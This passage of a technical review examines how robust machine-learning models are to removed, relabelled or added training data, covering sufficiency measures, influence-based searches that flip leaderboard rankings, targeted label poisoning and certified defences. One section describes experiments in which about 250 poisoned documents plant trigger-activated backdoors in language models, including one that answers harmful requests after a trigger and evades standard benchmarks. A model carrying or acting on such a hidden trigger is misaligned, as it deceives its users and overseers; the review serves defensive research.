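2. Start with no training examples and add a small random batch, or start with all of them and remove one. A batch is typically about 1% of the data.
3. Train a new model and measure its accuracy on the test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy reaches a threshold such as 95%, or until it drops below the threshold if the batches are being removed.
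5. Repeat the whole search with other random batches and, where possible, other splits.

If a search ends with *k* sufficient examples out of *n*, Model Sureness is

*U = (examples not needed) / (all examples) = (n − k)/n*

For MNIST, they shrank the images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 121 and trained a convolutional neural network, adding 100 images at a time. In the best of five searches, 2,500 of the 60,000 training images were enough for 95.2% accuracy, so *U* = 57,500/60,000 = 0.958.

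The 2,500 images are enough only for a target of 95% accuracy. With them, the network made 480 errors on the 10,000 test images, about seven times as many as the 66 it made when trained on all 60,000 images (99.34% accuracy).

The other case studies use 150 iris flowers of three species and 683 breast-tumour samples. Two of the models, the linear support vector machine (SVM) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), separate classes with straight boundaries. Hyperblocks are rules that require each measurement to lie within a range. K-nearest neighbours (k-NN) classifies an image by the most similar training images. The table gives the largest set of searches for each model. The neural network's averages are calculated from its five individual results.

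| Data | Model | Searches | Examples needed, mean (range) | Searches that reached 95% | Mean *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 105 training flowers | Linear SVM | 1,000 | 31.8 (10–100) | 91.9% | 0.70 |
| | LDA | 1,000 | 21.1 (10–100) | 98.1% | 0.80 |
| Iris, two species | Hyperblocks | 1,000 | 74.4 (22–105) | 29.5% | 0.29 |
| Breast tumours, 478 training samples | Linear SVM | 100 | 21 (20–60) | 99% | 0.96 |
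| | LDA | 100 | 37 (10–120) | 100% | 0.92 |
| MNIST, 60,000 training images | k-NN | 100 | 9,600 (no variation) | 100% | 0.84 |
| | Neural network | 5 | 2,800 (2,500–3,200) | 100% | 0.95 |

These figures don't match the abstract, which reports that the method removed 20% to 80% of the training data, about 50% on average. The mean *U* reaches 0.96, and *U* in single searches ranges from 0, when hyperblocks needed every example, to 0.98, when LDA needed 10 of the 478 tumour samples.

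Some entries also reflect the procedure more than the model. The SVM on tumour data nearly always passed with its first batch of 20, so the batch size limited its *U*, and a smaller batch might have raised it. All 100 k-NN searches ended at exactly 9,600 images and 97.2% accuracy, which is odd because the batches were random and the stopping point was 95%. Elsewhere Williams and Kovalerchuk report that 4,000 to 6,000 images are often enough for the same model. The hyperblock results count up to 105 training flowers, although the two species have only 100 between them. About 70% of the hyperblock searches never reached 95%, so their mean *U* has little meaning without the success rate.

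*U* also depends on the accuracy threshold and the size of the dataset, neither of which has anything to do with the model's stability. In one example with the iris data, the SVM needed 10 flowers for 95% accuracy and 80 for 99%, so raising the threshold lowers *U* from 0.90 to 0.24. If someone collected another 60,000 digits and 2,500 were still enough, *U* would rise from 0.958 to 0.979 with no change in the smaller model. Because the batches are random, the search in effect finds the point at which random sampling first reaches the threshold. A high *U* therefore indicates that the task is easy at that threshold for the amount of data available.

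A better search can find a smaller subset, so random batches give only a lower limit on the highest possible *U*. Williams and Kovalerchuk reached 96.2% accuracy on MNIST with 1,829 full-size images, using coreset code from DeepCore and a different network. They still consider their own result more trustworthy, after dividing each *U* by the number of pixels. That adjustment favors small images, but image size has no bearing on how far accuracy depends on the choice of training examples. The crossing point is also noisy in the coreset results, where 1,859 images gave 96.5% and 3,000 gave 95.7%.

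### Some subset or every subset

A high *U* shows that at least one reduced training set works. To call a model robust to the loss of data, one has to know that every reduced set that might plausibly arise would work. With *k* for the size of the subset and *r* for the number of lost examples, the two claims are:

- **Sufficiency:** there is a subset of *k* examples on which accuracy is at least *T*.
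- **Robustness:** accuracy is at least *T* on every subset that leaves out at most *r* examples.

Removing every image of a 7 from the MNIST training set leaves about 54,000 images, more than 20 times as many as the 2,500 that were enough. A network trained on those 54,000 never learns to answer "7", so it gets about a tenth of the test images wrong and misses the 95% threshold. The model can therefore do without 96% of its data if that 96% is well chosen, yet still fail after losing a particular 10%. Nobody is likely to lose all the 7s by accident, but a hospital's data could easily lack a ward or an age group.

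A training set that contains a sufficient subset may not be sufficient itself, because adding data can lower accuracy. In one search on the iris data, accuracy fell from 91% to 89% when the training set grew from 35 flowers to 40. Williams and Kovalerchuk suggest that such drops can reveal noisy or ambiguous examples, a useful by-product of the search.

Williams and Kovalerchuk mainly address the problem of unrepresentative subsets by repeating the search. They accept that a single subset cannot justify more trust, so they run many searches to see how much the results vary. This helps with bad luck in random sampling. If five random subsets of the same size all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence, while 100 passes lower that limit to about 3%. They ran enough searches on the iris data to find large differences, with 10 flowers enough in some cases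 and 90 too few in others. But random sampling almost never leaves out a whole ward. Williams and Kovalerchuk recognize this and plan to look for worst-case splits and compute *U* for them, but they have not yet done so.

Duplicates raise *U* without improving the model. Suppose a dataset has 100 different examples, of which 50 are enough, so *U* = 0.5. Copying every example ten times raises *U* to 0.95 without adding any information. The copies protect against the accidental loss of a few files, but not against an error that occurs in all ten copies of an example. Williams and Kovalerchuk concede that high redundancy may come from repeated or nearly identical examples. Anyone who uses *U* as evidence should therefore remove duplicates first.

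The stopping rule also misuses the test set, which should play no part in building a model but here decides when to stop adding data. The test score is checked after every batch, and the search ends at the first pass, which favours lucky scores. With 10,000 test digits, luck shifts the score by only a few tenths of a point. But the iris test set has only 45 flowers, and a model passes if it gets at least 43 right. A model whose true accuracy is 90% would pass a single check about 16% of the time, and a search may involve many checks. The remedy is to use a separate validation set to decide when to stop, and then measure accuracy once on test data that the search has not used.

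Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a rare group. Suppose 3% of patients have an unusual form of pneumonia, and the reduced training set contains no example of it. A classifier that gets all of those patients wrong and 98% of the others right still scores 95.1%, so the missing examples are classed as unnecessary. Feldman's theory of the long tail implies that small subsets will often lose such cases, since many rare subpopulations appear only once in the full set. Williams and Kovalerchuk allow other stopping criteria, such as a limit on the number of malignant tumours that a model misses. Such criteria would help for groups that someone has labelled, but their case studies all use overall accuracy.

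They do not claim that *U* settles whether to trust a model. They regard trust as a human judgement and propose asking domain experts whether reaching the same accuracy with much less data gives them more reason for confidence. If the experts disagree, another measure is needed. This limit is fair, but an expert's agreement can't supply the missing evidence about other subsets. A doctor who hears that 80% of the data was unnecessary may reasonably think that any 80% could have been left out.

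### Choosing data for fairness and robustness

A subset that is enough for accuracy may not be enough for other purposes. Das, Nag and colleagues (2024), in *VTruST*, select training data for a combination of goals, with a weight *λ* between 0 and 1 that the user sets:

*V = λ × V(accuracy) + (1 − λ) × V(fairness)*

VTruST gives each training example an accuracy value, which is the drop in validation loss when the model takes a training step on that example. TracIn adds up the same quantity. The fairness value depends on how the step changes the gap in loss between two groups, such as men and women, among people with the same true outcome. A third value, for robustness, uses the loss on deliberately corrupted validation data and can replace either of the others. During training, VTruST keeps a fixed number of examples and swaps in a new one when the swap better reproduces the total value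 of training on all the data.

Das and colleagues tested the method on data about criminal reoffending, income and medical spending. The table compares models trained on all the data, on a random 60%, and on the 60% that VTruST selected. The gap is the largest difference between groups with the same true outcome, and a smaller gap is fairer.

| Data | All data: error, gap | Random 60%: error, gap | VTruST 60%: error, gap |
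|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.15 |
| Income | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.11 |
| Medical spending | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.01 |

On the reoffending data, all three training sets give almost the same error, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one over another. But the gap between groups is twice as large with all the data as with VTruST's selection. The results come from three runs, and the gap varied a lot between runs on the random subsets.

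Das and colleagues begin their robustness experiments by adding altered copies of the training images. For CIFAR-10, this expands the training set from 50,000 images to 200,000 and raises accuracy on corrupted test images from 84.0% to 90.1%. VTruST then selects 80,000 of the 200,000 images. Training on these gives 88.2% accuracy on corrupted images, and accuracy on clean images is about one percentage point lower than with the original training set. The selected subset is therefore larger than the original dataset. Robustness here means accuracy on corrupted test images, not stability when the training data change.

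## Searches for the smallest change that alters a result

A sufficient subset shows that a model does not need one particular part of its data. Safety engineers often want to know instead the smallest change to the data that would reverse a result. The change may remove training examples, relabel them or add new ones.

If retraining a model without ten of its training X-rays flips a patient's diagnosis, that diagnosis is fragile, however the search found those ten. When a search finds no such group, a better search might still find one. Only an exhaustive search, or a mathematical argument that replaces one, can rule that out. A set of 57,477 examples has about 1.65 billion pairs and more than 10²¹ groups of five, and an exhaustive search would have to retrain the model for each. Most searches therefore use a shortcut to pick a few candidate groups and retrain only for those.

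### Dropping the most influential examples

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, designed a shortcut for statistical studies, where a conclusion often rests on the sign of one number, such as the effect of a policy on household spending. It has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data and choose the number whose sign decides the conclusion.
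2. Use the influence function to estimate how far dropping each example would push that number towards the opposite sign.
3. Sort the examples from the largest push to the smallest, and add up the pushes from the top until the total is enough to change the sign.
4. Drop those examples, fit the model again and check whether the sign has changed.

The number of examples in step 3, as a share of the dataset, measures robustness. Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results of well-known economics studies, even where the standard errors were small. A standard error describes how much a result would vary between random samples, but the procedure removes examples that all push the result the same way, and a random sample would almost never leave out only those.

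Step 4 gives a guaranteed minimum for the worst case, because the worst group of that size must change the result at least as much as the group the search found. Step 3 alone gives only a prediction. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to biology, notes that the prediction is most accurate for small groups. The prediction can still fail for a single example with high leverage, such as (4, 8) in the four-point regression.

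### Two votes and a leaderboard

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to leaderboards of language models. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then gives each model *i* a score *θᵢ*, chosen to fit the votes under the Bradley–Terry model:

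*Pr[i beats j] = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))*

Fitting these scores is a logistic regression in which each vote is a training example. The loss is convex, so influence estimates are better justified here than in a deep network.

Huang and colleagues test whether first place can change by comparing the leader with each rival, starting with the closest. They rank all the votes by their influence on the gap between the two scores, drop the most influential ones and refit. The dropped votes may involve any models, not just those two. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but they acknowledge that the search may miss others. The search takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

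Dropping two of the 57,477 human votes in the Chatbot Arena data changed the top-ranked model, and dropping three changed the top five. The two votes were both losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. (One passage of the paper reverses the two models, but removing a model's losses should raise its score.) The table gives results for several leaderboards and two sports datasets.

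| Ranking | Judge | Results dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
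| Professional basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Professional tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |

Two votes in 57,477 can barely change a score, so the top two models must have been almost level. Their order is fragile, but their scores may be quite stable, and it is better to treat the two models as tied. Rankings that account for uncertainty should do this automatically. Even so, Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where one model was the sole leader after accounting for uncertainty, but lost that position when they dropped a small share of the votes.

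Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench rankings are less fragile because the benchmark uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, which may leave wider score gaps between neighbouring models. They found that fragility depends on the size of those gaps, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

### Why ranking can miss the worst group

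Adding up the influences of individual training examples ignores how the examples interact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that this method can select the wrong group even in linear regression.

Leverage alone can make the ranking wrong, because the true effect is the estimate divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the leverage. An example with an estimate of 1 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of about 1.1. Another with an estimate of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5 ranks lower, although its true effect is 1.6.

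Correcting for leverage puts single examples in the right order, but it doesn't do the same for groups. If the data contain *c* identical copies of an example, each with leverage *h*, removing all of them has

*c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)*

times the effect of removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4, this is 1.2/0.2, or 6. While one copy remains, it holds the fit nearly in place, so each copy looks unimportant by itself. Suppose removing one copy has an effect of 1, and two unrelated examples have effects of 2 each. A search for the worst pair would choose the unrelated examples, with a combined effect of 4, and miss the copies, with 6. Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and expect it from clusters of similar examples as well as exact copies.

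The effects of removing examples can also cancel each other out. Removing either of two examples alone may raise a prediction, but once the first is gone, the model fits the remaining data differently, and removing the second lowers the prediction. Removing both then raises the prediction less than removing only the more influential one.

An adaptive search handles cancellation better. It removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every influence and repeats. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the worst pair under cancellation, as long as the most influential example belongs to that pair. It fails in the case with the copies because it first removes one of the unrelated examples and never puts it back. In tests on concrete strength, simulated waveforms and, with a small neural network, handwritten digits, the adaptive search found groups that were more damaging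 than those found by simple ranking at every group size. Nobody knows how close those groups came to the worst possible. The search also needs a refit, or an approximation to one, at every step.

The same weakness appears when people use the ranking to decide which examples to keep. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), networks trained on the digits with the highest individual influences did worse than networks trained on random digits. The chosen subsets left out whole classes. Hu and colleagues raise a related doubt about the linear datamodeling score, which adds up separate contributions and so may favour methods that also assume contributions are additive.

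### Removing images from a network's training set

For deep networks, Ilyas and colleagues ran the search with datamodels, whose coefficients come from retraining on random subsets of the training data. For each test image, they ranked the training images by coefficient and looked for the fewest top-ranked images whose removal would make the network misclassify the test image. They estimate that removing 40 of the 50,000 training images is enough to cause a misclassification for 20% of the CIFAR-10 test images, with a different 40 for each. Less accurate attribution methods found fewer of these fragile images. Datamodels may have missed some too, so the true share could be higher than 20%.

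Relabelling was more effective than removal. Mislabelling 35 training images, again chosen separately for each test image, was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test set. Removing images changes a prediction only if the prediction depends on those particular images. A picture of a horse that resembles hundreds of training horses can still be classified correctly after 40 of them are removed. But 35 similar horses labelled "deer" are evidence for the wrong answer, and they can outweigh the correctly labelled images that remain.

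### Relabelling to change one prediction

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how few training labels an attacker would have to change to get one target input assigned to a chosen class. They assume the attacker knows that the victim uses a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, but not how the victim trains it. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes for which some linear classifier fits every training label, including the changed ones, and assigns the target to the chosen class. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels among 1,404 training digits is enough for some such classifier to label it a 4.

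Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of changes, but nobody knows a method that finds the smallest set quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Gupta and colleagues turn each point and each link into a training example, arranged so that flipping the target requires, in effect, relabelling at least one end of every link. A fast way to measure robustness would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, which nobody has managed to do in decades of trying.

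They settle for a lower and an upper limit on the answer. For the lower limit, they split the training set into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. A classifier that fits the whole set after some number of changes also fits each part, so the total can't exceed the true answer. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target with the chosen label, train a classifier and count how many original labels it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the classifier fit perfectly. The table gives averages over test inputs for four of their 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the target the chosen class after training on the changed labels.

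| Data | Training examples | Lower limit | Upper limit | Target flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| Film reviews (word counts) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The lower and upper limits are usually far apart, and the averages hide large differences between cases. In the census data, the lower limit was zero for most people but above 500 for 5%.

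The definition also weakens both limits because it requires a classifier that fits every label, while most trained classifiers get some of their training labels wrong. In the ten-image hospital example, six patients are healthy and four have pneumonia. Suppose the classifier can only give everyone the more common label. Changing two healthy labels makes pneumonia the majority and flips every prediction. Under Gupta and colleagues' definition, however, the answer is six, because "pneumonia" fits all ten labels only after all six healthy ones change. Their lower limit would also be six, so a user can't conclude from it that fewer changes are harmless. A high number may simply mean that no linear classifier fits the data well.

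Results on the film reviews suggest that the difference matters in practice. An earlier method that uses the victim's training procedure proposed changing an average of 67 labels per review, compared with the upper limit of 1,758. These changes produced the chosen class in 61% of tests.

### Every dataset that might have been

Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) consider every dataset that someone might plausibly have collected instead of the one at hand. Training a model on each would give a range of predictions for one person. A prediction is robust if the whole range stays within a stated distance of the original prediction or, in classification, if the class never changes.

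They illustrate this with a company that uses a model trained on its current staff to set salaries. Suppose discrimination may have lowered each woman's pay by up to $10,000. The plausible datasets are then those in which each woman's salary is between the recorded amount and $10,000 more. The model's proposed salary for a new employee is originally $73,000, but it ranges from $68,000 to $83,000 across the plausible datasets.

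For linear regression, Meyer and colleagues can find the exact range when only the labels are uncertain. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

*ŷ = Σ zᵢyᵢ*

The numbers *zᵢ* depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Changing label *i* by *δ* therefore moves the prediction by *zᵢδ*, whatever happens to the other labels, so the worst *k* changes are the *k* with the largest individual effects. Ranking by individual effect fails for removal because removing an example, unlike changing a label, changes the curvature of the loss.

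In the four-point regression, *zᵢ* for the slope is *xᵢ*/30. If at most two labels are wrong, each by at most 1, the slope moves most when the errors are at *x* = 3 and *x* = 4. It can move by up to 7/30, so it lies between 1.30 and 1.77. This range covers every choice of two labels, so in this case a failed search does prove robustness.

Meyer and colleagues measured how many test predictions could not change class under different rates of label error:

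| Data | 0.1% of labels wrong | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approvals | 93.9% | 61.3% | 33.7% | 0.4% |
| Income above $50,000 (Wisconsin) | 91.1% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 98.3% | 84.4% | 60.8% | 13.1% |

If 1% of the income labels may be wrong, nearly half of the predictions could each be flipped by some set of wrong labels. The worst set is different for each prediction, and random mistakes would rarely fall on exactly those labels, so a typical set of errors wouldn't necessarily flip half of the predictions.

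The answer also depends heavily on which errors count as plausible. When Meyer and colleagues allowed changes to 12% of the income labels, no prediction was robust. When they allowed changes only to the labels of white people recorded as high earners, more than 60% of predictions were robust. This rose to over 95% when they allowed changes only to the labels of Black people recorded as low earners, largely because Black people made up less than 2% of the data. In four of the five states they studied, predictions for men were consistently more robust than those for women. Someone who knows how the labels arose has to choose the set of plausible datasets, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that no choice is neutral.

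One suggestion is to pass a case to a person or decline to answer when the prediction isn't robust. Stronger regularization makes more predictions robust but lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Adding documents to a language model's training data

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so adding text is a more realistic threat than removing it. Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker needs more text to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more text.

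Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

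The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was producing meaningless text. Souly and colleagues measured it by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

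With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

They found a similar pattern with other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and much less on their share of the data. In fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training, they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the same language switch. It needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000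 examples or 100,000. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, and again the amount of clean data made little difference.

Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the change, because the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks. Test questions don't contain the trigger, so they don't cover the inputs that the attack targets.

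Producing meaningless text and switching to German are easy to detect, and they are much simpler behaviours than, say, an agent taking a harmful action in certain circumstances. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours require more documents. The models they trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters, small compared with today's leading systems.

Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor from early training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Training the model to answer in English even when asked in German, a small-scale imitation of safety training, almost eliminated it. They describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive.

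The experiments tested only three document counts and one way of writing the documents for the main attack, so they do not establish 250 as a threshold. They showed that 250 documents were enough and that 100 were not, but 100 documents written differently might have succeeded.

### A share of the data or a number of examples

For some outputs, the share of changed data determines the effect. In the ten-image hospital, the score is the share of images with pneumonia. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 takes two additional pneumonia images, compared with 200 in a hospital with 1,000 images and the same score. Every healthy image lowers the score, so more clean data offers more protection.

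A backdoor is different because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no examples of how to respond to it. This probably explains much of why more clean text did so little to dilute the attack. In Feldman's terms, the poisoned documents form a rare subpopulation of their own, and a model that learns well from rare examples will learn from these too. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

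Whether to measure changes as a share of the data or as an absolute count also depends on where they come from. If annotators mislabel 1% of images, a dataset ten times as large will contain about ten times as many errors, so a share is the natural unit. Meyer and colleagues use a share for this reason. An absolute count is more useful for an attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages, because that number stays the same however much other text the developer collects. A larger collection may even make the attack easier, because it draws on more sources that someone could tamper with.

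Which of two results is more fragile can depend on whether the removed data are measured by count or as a share of the dataset. In tests by Huang and colleagues, removing six matches changed the top tennis player, while changing the top basketball team took 17 games. The tennis ranking is more fragile by count, but the basketball ranking is more fragile by share, because the six matches were 2.2% of the tennis data and the 17 games were only 0.015% of the basketball data.

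A statement of robustness should therefore give the number of changed examples, the size of the dataset and the kind of change. An attack on the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained succeeded with 420,000 poisoned tokens, whereas a developer who considered only attacks on 0.1% of its training text would be looking for about 260 million.

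## Proofs that bounded data changes cannot alter a prediction

A certificate is a proof that no change to the training data within a stated limit, called the certified radius, can alter a given prediction. A failed search for such a change does not prove that none exists. Proofs about the inputs to a finished model are older and more developed. Training data are harder to deal with because one altered example can affect every later step of training.

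A radius means little unless we know what kind of change it permits. An attacker who can add ten images has much more freedom than one who can only flip ten labels or slightly change the pixels in ten images.

Most certificates cover one prediction at a time and guarantee only that it stays the same, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. Each prediction has its own proof, so the attacker may choose different changes for each prediction.

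A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that a permitted change could alter, and complete if it certifies every prediction that no permitted change can alter. Nearly all current methods are sound but incomplete, so a prediction without a certificate may still be safe.

### Certificates from voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates for deep networks by training many of them on separate data:

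1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each training example to one of *k* parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
2. They train one network on each part.
3. Each network votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

The assignment of an example to a part must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's place in a list, inserting one image at the top could move all the others to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix the random seed. Adding or removing one example then changes one part, and so at most one vote.

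Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "horse", 14 for "deer" and 6 for "dog". In the worst case, one added image makes a network switch from "horse" to "deer", which narrows the gap from 16 to 14. Eight added images can bring the vote to 22 each. If ties go to "horse", the prediction stands and the certified radius is 8. If ties go to "deer", the radius is 7, which leaves the vote at 23 to 21. In general,

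*radius = ⌊(winner's votes − rival's votes − t)/2⌋*

where *t* is 1 if ties go to the rival and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The strongest rival sets the radius.

Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new pixel values may put the image in a different part. The radius of 8 therefore covers only four altered images.

The proof also applies if an attacker has already added as many as eight images to the training data. Training without them would have given the same prediction, so the developer doesn't need a clean dataset to compute the certificate.

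Voting can also protect against backdoors, because the certificate applies to any input the networks receive, including one with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this works only if the trigger does not fool the model when the training data are clean.

### The price in accuracy

With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, each network trains on only about 1,000 photographs. The networks classify 56% of test images correctly on average, and their vote classifies 70% correctly. For half of the test images, the vote is correct and nine insertions or deletions in the training data cannot change it. Using more parts raises the highest possible radius, which is half the number of networks, but makes each network less accurate. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy falls to 56% and the median radius falls to five.

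Handwritten digits are easier. Levine and Feizi split MNIST into 3,000 parts of about 20 images each and trained a network on each part. Individual networks were right only half of the time, but their combined vote was right 93.4% of the time, with a median radius of 509.

The results are better if the images are trustworthy and only the labels may be wrong. Levine and Feizi then learn visual features from all the images without their labels, and train each classifier using the labels in its own part of the data. They assign images to parts without using the labels, so one flipped label affects only one classifier. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers reached 89.0% accuracy with a median radius of 392 flipped labels. For telling 1s from 7s, a special version certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The images probably form two clear groups even without labels,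 so a majority of correct labels is enough to identify each group.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained stronger guarantees from the same data by reusing each example in several networks according to a fixed pattern. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both voting methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when they use the most data-efficient learning algorithm, though that factor could still matter a great deal in practice.

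One weakness of the vote count is that it assumes a single bad example can control a network. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead examines how many flipped labels each network can withstand. Suppose it takes at least three flips to change any one network's vote in the horse example. The attacker must change nine votes to win, which takes at least 27 flips, so the radius rises from 8 to 26. With robust networks, splitting the training data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many.

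Small datasets can't be split into many parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies data whose examples are linked. On the smaller datasets, hardly any predictions were certified against even one change when an attacker could change both labels and links.

### Certificates from randomness

Another approach, randomized smoothing, adds so much randomness to the training data that a few changes make little difference. In 2020 Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to labels. In principle, their method flips each training label with a fixed probability, trains a classifier, repeats this many times and takes the most common prediction.

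Suppose there are two classes, each label flips with probability 0.4, and 80% of the classifiers predict pneumonia for a patient. If an attacker changes one label, its noisy versions are wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%, so many of the noisy datasets could have come from either the original or the changed labels. For any learning algorithm, the share of pneumonia predictions stays at or above 50.4% if four labels are changed, but changing five could lower it to 49.4%, so the certified radius is 4. However, most of the classifiers would do badly, because they are trained on labels that are right only 60% of the time.

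Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the average prediction without training thousands of models. Levine and Feizi report that Rosenfeld and colleagues' method reached less than 60% accuracy on MNIST and could not certify most images against even 200 flipped labels.

Bagging leaves out examples instead of adding noise. Each model trains on a small random sample, so most models never see the poisoned examples. If *m* of *n* examples are poisoned and each model draws *b* examples with replacement, the chance that a model sees none of them is

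*(1 − m/n)ᵇ*

If 60 of 60,000 training images are poisoned and each model trains on a sample of 100, the chance that a sample contains no poisoned image is 0.905. The attack can then move at most 9.5% of the votes. An answer with 70% of the votes keeps at least 60.5%, while a rival with 20% rises to at most 29.5%. Unlike with separate parts, the same example may appear in several models' samples. Researchers must estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

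### Differential privacy for groups of examples

Differential privacy builds the randomness into the learning algorithm. For any two datasets *A* and *B* that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes *S*,

*Pr[M(A) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(B) in S] + δ*

where *M* is the randomized algorithm, *ε* limits how much one example can change the odds, and *δ* allows a small chance of failure. Like uniform stability, this holds for every dataset.

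For a group of *k* examples, one can change them one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. This gives

*Pr[M(A) in S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(B) in S] + δ(1 + e^ε + ... + e^((k−1)ε))*

Suppose *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, and that 10% of training runs would produce a model that predicts a patient is healthy, while the other 90% would produce one that predicts pneumonia. With 16 training examples changed, at most 0.1 × e^1.6, or 49.5%, of runs would lead to a healthy prediction, so pneumonia would still be the more common prediction. With 17 changed, the limit is 54.7%, so pneumonia is no longer guaranteed to be more common. With *ε* = 1, the guarantee covers at most one change.

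This result concerns the most common prediction over many training runs. The one classifier a hospital installs might be among the 10% even if nobody has touched the data. Privacy also reduces accuracy, especially on rare cases. Feldman's calculations showed that any cap on the influence of single examples has this effect.

### A framework for backdoors

A backdoor attacker can change both the training data and the test input. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on four things: how many training examples the attacker alters, how much each example's features change, how much its label changes, and how much the test input changes. The attacker may alter training examples but not add or remove any.

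The defence combines bagging with random noise on the features, the labels and the test input. To certify a prediction, Rose and Oprea measure how far apart the noisy clean data and the noisy poisoned data can be, using an f-divergence:

*D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(Q/P)]*

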